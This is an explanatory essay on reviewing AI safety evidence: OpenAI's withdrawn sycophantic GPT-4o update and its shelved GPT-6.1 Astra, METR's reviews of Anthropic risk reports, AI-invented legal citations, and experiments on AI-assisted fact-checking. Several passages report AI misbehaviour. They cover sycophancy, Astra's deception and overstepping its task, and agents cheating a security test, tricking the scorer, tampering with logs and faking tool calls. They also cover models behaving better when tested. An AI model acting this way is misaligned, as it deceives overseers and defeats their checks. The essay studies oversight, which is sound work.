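Some expert testers were worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update, mainly because users in the trial had liked it.

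OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In one respect, approval in this case clearly depended on how answers came across. Users' ratings probably helped train the behaviour, and users' approval in the trial then helped get it released. Neither measure could show whether the model was agreeing with things that were false or bad for the user. Shapira and colleagues predict this kind of result when people rate answers to their own questions.

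The testers fit the pattern less well. They too were judging how the model came across, and its tone bothered some of them, but their impressions were more accurate than the test scores. Sycophancy is partly a fault of manner, so an experienced reader can notice it without looking anything up. The executives gave more weight to numbers that looked rigorous but didn't measure sycophancy than to an informal judgment that had partly detected it. A rule that measurements always outrank impressions would have led to the same release.

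This is the company's own account, published on 2 May, within days of the withdrawal. In it, the company doesn't say how many testers had doubts or how large the trial was, so outsiders can't tell how strong the warning looked at the time.

### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Before the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to stop a release. Afterwards it promised to treat these issues, along with problems with reliability or personality, as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if users liked the model.

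In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in software engineering, science and several other areas. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised task and the other of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

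Those evaluations address problems that users can easily miss, since agents often overclaim in their final messages. To score either one properly, testers need to know what the model did as well as what it said. Executives had to weigh favourable numbers against a feeling in 2025, but by 2026 they had an unfavourable number for the problem itself, which is much harder to dismiss.

The decision is consistent with OpenAI having kept its promise, but it is only one decision. The company was under unusual scrutiny, two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it might have been less cautious at another time. If a new model only has to score better than the previous one, a model that often deceives people would also pass as long as its predecessor deceived them more often.

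Employees and other AI agents may use a model long before the public does, so cancelling its launch doesn't remove all the risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections.

### A risk report that rested on a survey

Outsiders can seldom check whether a company's safety report supports its conclusion, because much of the evidence is private. METR, with access to some of the unpublished evidence, was able to check one section of the Risk Report that Anthropic published in February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe caused by its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

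Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model covered, scored so highly on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. With METR's review, readers can follow the answers from the survey form to the published conclusion.

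| Stage | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Survey form | The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" |
| First answers | 11 people chose that answer and 5 gave a different one |
| After Anthropic contacted the 5 | 15 people put the chance below 50%, and 1 never answered directly |
| Risk Report | "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" |
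| Conclusion | The risk of catastrophe is very low |

Someone who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. The sentence in the Risk Report could have read the same even if all 16 employees had privately thought the chance was 45%, which nobody would call very low. Anthropic had disclosed the five different first answers in the model's system card, but someone who read only the Risk Report would not have known about them.

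The survey's wording and follow-up also favoured reassuring answers. Employees were told at the start that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether to rule a risk level in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it received only summaries of them.

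METR also objected to how the report drew its conclusion from the survey. Even if AI can't replace researchers entirely, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and progress could still accelerate dangerously. The report also did not show that AI research would be automated before dangerous automation in other fields, such as biology.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. A reviewer who asked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved a report whose argument didn't support that conclusion. The next report might use the same kind of argument for a more dangerous model.

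METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or developers. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several steps in the argument weak. It was concerned that the model might behave better when it recognised a test, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

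Weeks without incident are better evidence against common problems than against rare ones. If a serious failure had a 1% chance of happening on any given day, the chance of 60 days without one would still be about 55% (0.99⁶⁰). Such weeks are stronger evidence about what a model can do, because so many people use it that some would probably notice if it could do a researcher's whole job.

### What outside reviewers can see

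| Review | What METR had access to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, other materials | METR judged a case that Anthropic had built |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, March 2026 | The full report, other materials | Same |
| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Only summaries of the follow-up conversations; Anthropic could veto publication |
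| Break-in by OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | Six days at OpenAI's offices | Mostly limited to one week of activity |

Outside reviewers have had real access. For the first of these, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared its draft with and without the passages it planned to hide, so METR could see what the public would miss. Outside review has also found a specific error. In its original review of the section on automated research, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing survey answer as a negative one. METR removed the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the text.

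The veto is a problem because it could leave the public with only the reviews that a company accepts. Anthropic didn't use it, made no redactions and let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never been published. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

A review of a company's argument also starts from the evidence that the company chose to present. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a more independent pilot study, in which METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

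The investigation of OpenAI's agents went furthest into the raw records. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to the report that beSpacific (2026) reposted. They were unpaid (noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, the security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

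Some of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, so an executive who read a summary of the test scores, or even a selection of transcripts, could have mistaken invented actions for real ones.

The report states that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This assurance is useful, but it can't cover records that the investigators never saw. In a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation*, one reader criticised OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents.

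A reviewer can also miss a problem because the people who wrote the report don't know about it. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, and when it disclosed the problem in August 2026, it also revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

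The February Risk Report came out during those eleven months. METR did not review its chemical and biological sections, but even a careful reader might have found nothing wrong with them, since Anthropic itself believed the filters were working. Comparing the number of conversations with the number of times the filters ran would have exposed the gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi covered it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

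### What the law makes companies write down

The law now requires some of this documentation. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

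| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Technical documentation, safety framework, model reports | Published framework, transparency reports |
| Who receives them | AI Office | The public, and a state office for incidents and some risk assessments |
| What officials can inspect | Documents and, if those aren't enough, the model itself, including its source code | Mostly what the company publishes or submits |
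| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The power to test a model matters most here, because it lets officials compare a company's description with how the model behaves. The European Commission has been able to use it since August 2026. California officials have no comparable right to carry out routine inspections, although the state's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

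OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both sets of rules, and makes its Irish subsidiary's board responsible for oversight in the EU. METR (2025) has published a free template for companies that follow the EU code, with headings including risk analysis, outside assessors and model reports. A template makes a company less likely to forget a subject, but it also makes it easier to produce a document that has all the required headings and little evidence under them.

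An official who checks only whether the right document exists will not notice if it fails to prove what it should. Solozobov (2026) calls this mistake the container fallacy and measures it in *DEMM-Bench*, a test with 64 artificial cases in which a reviewer must decide whether an AI agent's available records answer questions such as who authorised an action and under what policy. A simple rule that accepted the records whenever a trace was present claimed more than they supported in 75% of the cases. Solozobov built the cases by removing or degrading evidence, so the figure is weak evidence of how often real records fall short, but it shows that the presence of a record can be a poor guide to what it proves.

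### Professionals who signed invented sources

Clients and courts take a professional's signature to mean that a qualified person is responsible for the text. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a report assessing a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

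Deloitte published a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed. That may be so, but readers had been relying on the references to judge whether the recommendations were sound.

Rudge was suspicious because one of the references credited a colleague whose work he knew with a book he had never heard of. The reference would have looked like all the others to a reader outside the field. Deloitte's reviewers could have found the error without expertise by searching for the book, or for a random sample of the references.

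Lawyers have made the same mistake in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions, and it made some up. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it answered yes. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, then signed the filing without looking up the cases. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

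In US federal courts, lawyers who sign a document certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, who trusted ChatGPT, and neither read the decisions. The airline's lawyers had a reason to look up the cases and knew where to look, and they discovered the problem when they couldn't find them.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It contained several hundred cases by the end of 2025 and was growing quickly. Many involve people who represented themselves, so the total is not a count of professional failures. The database also includes only fabrications that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate.

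Invented references are among the easiest errors for a signatory to catch, because anyone can search for the record of a real case or book. Checking that a real source supports the claim it is cited for takes much longer. Professionals who sign without doing the quick check probably often skip the slow one too.

### The Nimrod safety case

Organisations approved safety documents without scrutiny long before they had AI. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009.

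The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it was acceptably safe to fly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work between 2001 and 2004, and a team at the Ministry of Defence completed it. The safety case should have identified the danger that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but had given the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The technology company QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without having read the reports.

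Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. People saw the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed, and those who approved it never separated the aircraft's record from the quality of the argument. METR also gave weight to a period without accidents when it judged Opus 4.6, but it read Anthropic's argument closely, listed the weak steps and explained how much of its agreement came from outside that argument.

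Some AI developers now want safety cases of their own. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Full safety cases remain a long-term aim, and OpenAI doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, the safety case for the Nimrod, a type of aircraft that engineers had studied for decades, failed because hardly anyone with authority read it critically.

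Haddon-Cave recommended that safety cases be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. Anthropic's August 2026 report is 186 pages long, by ai.rud.is's count. A subject this complicated may need that much detail, but an executive or official with only a few hours to read it will have to rely on somebody's summary.

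## Helping human reviewers check the evidence

Checks like the one the lawyer Peter LoDuca skipped take time. An AI system can do part of the work, such as searching, picking out a passage or pointing to a likely error, but the reviewer then has to trust that the system did its part properly.

| Shown beside the output | What it saves the reviewer | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
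| AI verdict | The whole check | That the AI is right |
| Explanation | Finding and interpreting the evidence | That its facts and reasoning are right |
| Critique | Locating a possible error | That the error is real and the rest is sound |
| Quotation | Finding the passage | That the page is reliable and the text around the quotation doesn't change its meaning |
| Search results | Choosing search terms | That the search missed nothing important |
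| Source opened at the relevant place | Finding the source and the passage | That nothing elsewhere in it says otherwise |

Reviewers take longer with quotations, search results and sources than with verdicts and explanations, because they have to draw a conclusion themselves rather than accept or reject one.

### Explanations that mislead when they are wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this trade-off in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. With only the claim, the workers were right 59% of the time. Ten passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73%, and an explanation by ChatGPT raised it to 74%. The explanation looked like the better choice because workers took about one minute per claim with it, compared with two and a half with the passages.

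But when the explanation reached the wrong conclusion, people who read it were right only 35% of the time. On the same claims, people with the passages were right 54% of the time, and people with neither were right 49% of the time. Showing the passages and the explanation together reduced this loss of accuracy but gave no better accuracy than the passages alone.

The same problem appeared in 2026 when Irons and colleagues had people check details from news articles. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with three retrieved paragraphs and 80.8% with an AI explanation, and these differences were not statistically significant. The overall figures conceal a large difference in what people did with wrong answers. About 70% of the answers were right, so if people accepted right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b,

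acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3b

accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b).

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 0.5 + (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ 0.6. For the explanation, b is 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The experiment tested explanations under unfavorable conditions. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, and it only sometimes pointed out when the answer was wrong. An AI instructed to look for errors would probably mislead people less. Participants rated the explanations no more trustworthy than the articles or paragraphs, but their trust in the system that had produced the answers rose.

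Retrieved paragraphs have weaknesses too. Irons and colleagues searched using the words of the answer, so a wrong answer brought up the paragraphs that most resembled it. People given the paragraphs rejected more right answers than people given the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't contain enough evidence to confirm those answers. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge a claim only 81.5% of the time.

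### Google DeepMind's test with fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of help for people checking the accuracy of AI replies, a job that AI companies need people to do. Working at Google DeepMind, they collected 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters specially trained in fact-checking gave three verdicts on the accuracy of each sentence, and the majority verdict served as the reference.

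The researchers also built an AI fact-checker. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Ordinary raters, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts on these 280 sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638, where it was right about 92% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.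 They chose the cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

They then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences on which it was less accurate than people. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the AI's output or none of it. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
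|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures, since the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 is about 69.8. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy a lot when the AI was right and lowered it by about as many points when the AI was wrong. Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised it when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the AI had sometimes found good evidence and then misread it.

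A program had confirmed that the quotations appeared word for word on the web pages. This approach goes back at least to GopherCite, a 2022 DeepMind model that supported its answers with verified quotations. The check rules out invented quotations, like those in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, but the researchers still warned raters that a genuine quotation could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

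Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference (68.7%). A pair of opposing fact-checks, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't, produced the lowest accuracy (64.9%), though not significantly below that of unaided raters. The pair had at least twice as much on-screen text as any other kind of help, and many raters may have ignored it.

In a further round, several people with search results and quotations judged each doubtful sentence. Their majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%. That is two points above the unaided majority, but practice probably contributed to the gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues later found a negligible difference in overall accuracy between practised raters with the quotations (90.5%) and without them (90.3%). Showing practised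 raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The harm from showing verdicts and reasoning is therefore better established than the benefit from showing evidence. Most of the improvement over the AI alone came from choosing which sentences to give to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a similar result in another fact-checking experiment, where showing people the AI's predictions added negligible benefit once the AI handled selected cases by itself.

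### Critiques as help for people

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques of code, did better than individual people. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did no better than it did alone. Finding more of the real problems also meant inventing more false ones.

A longer list of problems does little to help a reviewer who can't tell real ones from invented ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, proposes showing critiques to raters but warns that people who are "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Code reviewers have an advantage because they can run the program to see whether it fails as described, while fact-checkers usually have to find another source.

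### Citations that nobody opens

A citation lets a reader check a claim, but it protects against false claims only if somebody reads the source. A link can lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports written by 14 language models. The links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but factual support for the claims was the weakest point for every provider. That support got worse when models searched more, even though the links looked as good as before. A reader who clicks a link and finds a page on the right subject therefore still has little evidence that the page supports the claim.

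How often cited sources support an AI system's claims varies widely across systems and tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the source supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. It also cites a test based on tasks from users of the AI search company Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

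Suppose two reports each have 50 citations. In the first, 78% of the citations support their claims, which leaves 11 that don't. In the second, 94% do, which leaves three. A reader who opens five citations at random has a 73% chance of finding at least one bad one in the first report, but only a 28% chance in the second. Opening a few links can therefore expose a careless report, but it can't show that every claim in a better one is supported.

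A reader also can't judge accuracy by how often a system cites sources. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often (84.7%) but ranked third for accuracy (93.7%), while GPT-5 ranked second for citing sources (97.8%) and fifth for accuracy (85.0%). The study found no significant relationship between citation rate and accuracy, though six chatbots are too few to reveal a modest one.

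*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that individual claims were more factual when a page the system had cited or retrieved supported them. Readers have to open the page to check whether it supports the claim, and few do. In a user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants clicked references about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the system whose references they used most. They were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

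Clicking is rarer still in ordinary searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to pages where Google showed an AI Overview, its AI-written summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives matching figures from 900 US adults whose browsing the Pew Research Center analysed in March 2025, so both probably report the same measurement. Someone who looks up a film's running time has little reason to check the source, and the figure doesn't show what a paid reviewer would do. But it suggests that developers can't rely on users to find bad citations.

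People read evidence much more when it is easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims each, with an AI verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two pieces of evidence that opened in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both pieces for every claim, and only three never opened any. In the earlier studies they cite, where people had to follow links to other sites, the rate was between 10% and 28%.

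Explanations made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% for two kinds of explanation. Yet people with explanations were not significantly more likely to rely on a wrong verdict, unlike those in Si and colleagues' experiment. Having the evidence available may have protected them, but the experiment can't show this directly because everyone had it. Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of judging the claim false, which made it easy to avoid relying on a doubtful verdict.

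*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, also reports that people relied less on the AI's advice when they used the evidence. This may be partly because people who already distrusted the AI were more inclined to look at the evidence.

People can judge evidence by its wording too, because evidence is itself a text. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources and told participants to assume that the evidence was reasonably reliable, but some still tried to guess the sources and took the presence of statistics as a sign of quality. Pradhan and Goley's language models also took impossible statistics as a sign of quality.

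### Research after seeing the answer

Even reviewers who open the sources may look mainly for reasons to agree. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, began by reanalysing a result from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

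The transcripts suggest otherwise for the general-knowledge questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues think that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

This strategy can succeed without anyone catching an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and a model is right on 70% of any subset of them. If the person answers those 40 and the model answers the rest, together they get 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 right, compared with 70 for the model alone. If a later model also knows those 40 answers and is still right on 70% of the rest, it scores 82 by itself and the person adds nothing.

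The message counts are only suggestive, because people may also write more when a question is harder. For the questions about long stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy and people couldn't have known the answers beforehand, so the simple strategy doesn't explain the success there.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In both experiments the model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

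In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, significantly less often than if they had always accepted the model's answer. A randomly chosen half read an argument for each side before the conversation. This half was right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy, while the other half was right 69% of the time, which was significantly worse. In an extended version, Recchia and colleagues (2025) add that the opposing arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although this analysis was exploratory and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

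The second experiment gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimates, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and revised them again. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

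The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Specialists who looked at the lists for questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Many took the lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer". SAURON, the AI reviewer of agents' work, has a rule against this inference.

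Research helped somewhat, since people's confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right. Their confidence still rose when GPT-4 was wrong, but that doesn't prove that seeing its answer first caused their mistakes. There may be misleading material online about the questions GPT-4 got wrong, and someone who started without an answer could have reached the same conclusion.

Ten people started without seeing an answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two did worse than almost all of them. This group was very small and was recruited separately, so its results can't show whether hiding the answer improves accuracy.

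Even at equal accuracy, a reviewer who hasn't seen the answer may be more useful. If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer is right 73% of the time and their errors are independent, then an answer on which they agree is right with probability

(0.75 × 0.73) ÷ (0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27) ≈ 0.89.

Some questions are hard for everyone, so real errors overlap and the true figure would be lower. But if the reviewer has mostly followed the model, their agreement adds almost nothing to the 75%.

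### Time, skill and money

Time limits make deferring to the AI more attractive. Participants in Warren and colleagues' first pilot had no limit, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI, which is good behavior if the goal is accurate verdicts. The researchers wanted to study how people used the AI's output, so they changed the task and added a limit of five minutes per claim.

More time doesn't guarantee a better check. Wen and colleagues gave readers the passage and only three minutes, but Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers about 20 minutes, and they still accepted many wrong answers. Few took longer when they could. Non-experts in surgery or contract law may not know which detail matters, and extra time helps little if they keep looking in the wrong place.

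Retrieved evidence also doesn't always save time. Using it was faster than reading a whole article in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but every kind of AI help made Jain and colleagues' raters slower than raters who worked alone, possibly because those working alone often did little research. Search results without quotations took longest.

Paying for accuracy had mixed effects. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. With the bonus, unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still misled when the AI was wrong. Recchia and colleagues paid their second group of freelancers an extra $15 for each correct answer, and research still increased this group's confidence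 in wrong answers.

The freelancers' basic pay was $17.50 per question, slightly more than a lawyer's judgment cost in *JudgmentBench*. Their verdicts were about as accurate as accepting GPT-4's answer every time. Experts in the subject might have done better, but none of these experiments gave them the same help. Irons and colleagues expect professional data curators, who know how source documents are organised, to be less inclined to accept an AI's explanation.

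Careful review is expensive, so it matters which outputs people review. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, raters with search results and quotations judged about 15 sentences per paid hour. With six raters per sentence, reviewing the 280 sentences the AI was unsure about would take about 112 hours, while reviewing all 1,918 would take 767. This saving depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because no one will check the sentences it gets wrong with confidence.

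## Designing and testing a review around evidence

A reviewer with limited time has to choose which claims to check, what to read first and what to do about claims they can't settle. Suppose a company wants to release an AI agent. An AI system has written a safety summary with 40 factual claims, followed by an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The reviewer has to tell executives whether they can rely on the summary. The six steps in the table combine methods from earlier experiments with some untested proposals, and nobody appears to have tested all six together.

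| Step | What the reviewer does | Experimental support |
|---|---|---|
| Set the questions | Lists what any such summary should establish, before opening this one | Proposal; part of a system that worked, but untested alone |
| Split | Breaks the summary into single claims | Proposal; several AI fact-checkers do this, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| Locate | Gets an exact source location for each claim | Some for AI reviewers, mixed for people |
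| Check | Reads the source before the summary's argument or anyone's verdict | Some for AI reviewers, very little for people |
| Record | Writes down the source, the finding and the strength of the evidence | Proposal, with some data on repeatability |
| Decide | Applies a rule set in advance, with "undecided" as a possible result | Proposal |

### One summary, from claims to decision

The reviewer's list might include questions about which version of the agent the company tested and whether outsiders tried to get around its safeguards. With the list, the reviewer can notice if the summary doesn't address one of these questions, which checking only the summary's own claims would not reveal.

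An assistant, human or AI, then splits the summary into separate claims. "The agent refused 485 of 500 dangerous requests and asks before deleting files" becomes two claims, since either could be false while the other is true. The assistant finds the source for each claim and rewrites the claim as a neutral question. The reviewer receives "How many of the 500 dangerous requests did the agent refuse?" and a line number in the test log, but not the figure of 485. They see the claim only after writing down their own answer.

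Four of the 40 entries might look like this:

| Claim | Source | Finding | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refused 485 of 500 dangerous requests | Test log, final count | Supported | Company's own test |
| The agent asks before deleting files | User manual, page 12 | Supported | Company's description only |
| Outside testers found no way around the filter | Testers' report, page 6 | Contradicted, because they found one | Independent test |
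| Staff investigate every alert within a day | None supplied | Undecided | None |

The reviewer sends the summary back because they had decided beforehand that one contradicted claim about a safeguard would be enough. The claim about alerts goes to the executives as an open question and doesn't count as a pass.

Reading the source before the claim should help because the claim shapes what the reviewer expects to find. A false note from a supposed expert has led AI judges to abandon conclusions they had just confirmed. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to the neutral question. They had AI models decide whether a formal specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, matched a request in English. One model described the specification in plain English without seeing the request, and another compared that description with the request. In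 one mismatch, the request was to remove the first item from a list, but the specification removed the last.

Balanced accuracy was 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than when a single model saw both texts, depending on the formal language. Better instructions accounted for 3 to 5 points of this gain. The score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points when the researchers let the describing model see the request, so hiding the request helped only a little. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. For specifications written in Lean, the method caught 88.4% of real mismatches, while a single model with the same instructions caught 95.9%. A version in which the judge also saw the specification had almost no advantage with the strongest judge. There is less evidence about people, since only ten of the freelancers who researched difficult questions started without seeing an AI's answer.

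Older product-security standards record the strength of evidence separately from the finding, and *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. In the study, AI judges used only code and documentation to rate 30 publicly available agents on 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets. The judges could not settle on an overall level for 12 of the agents because they had not seen the necessary files.

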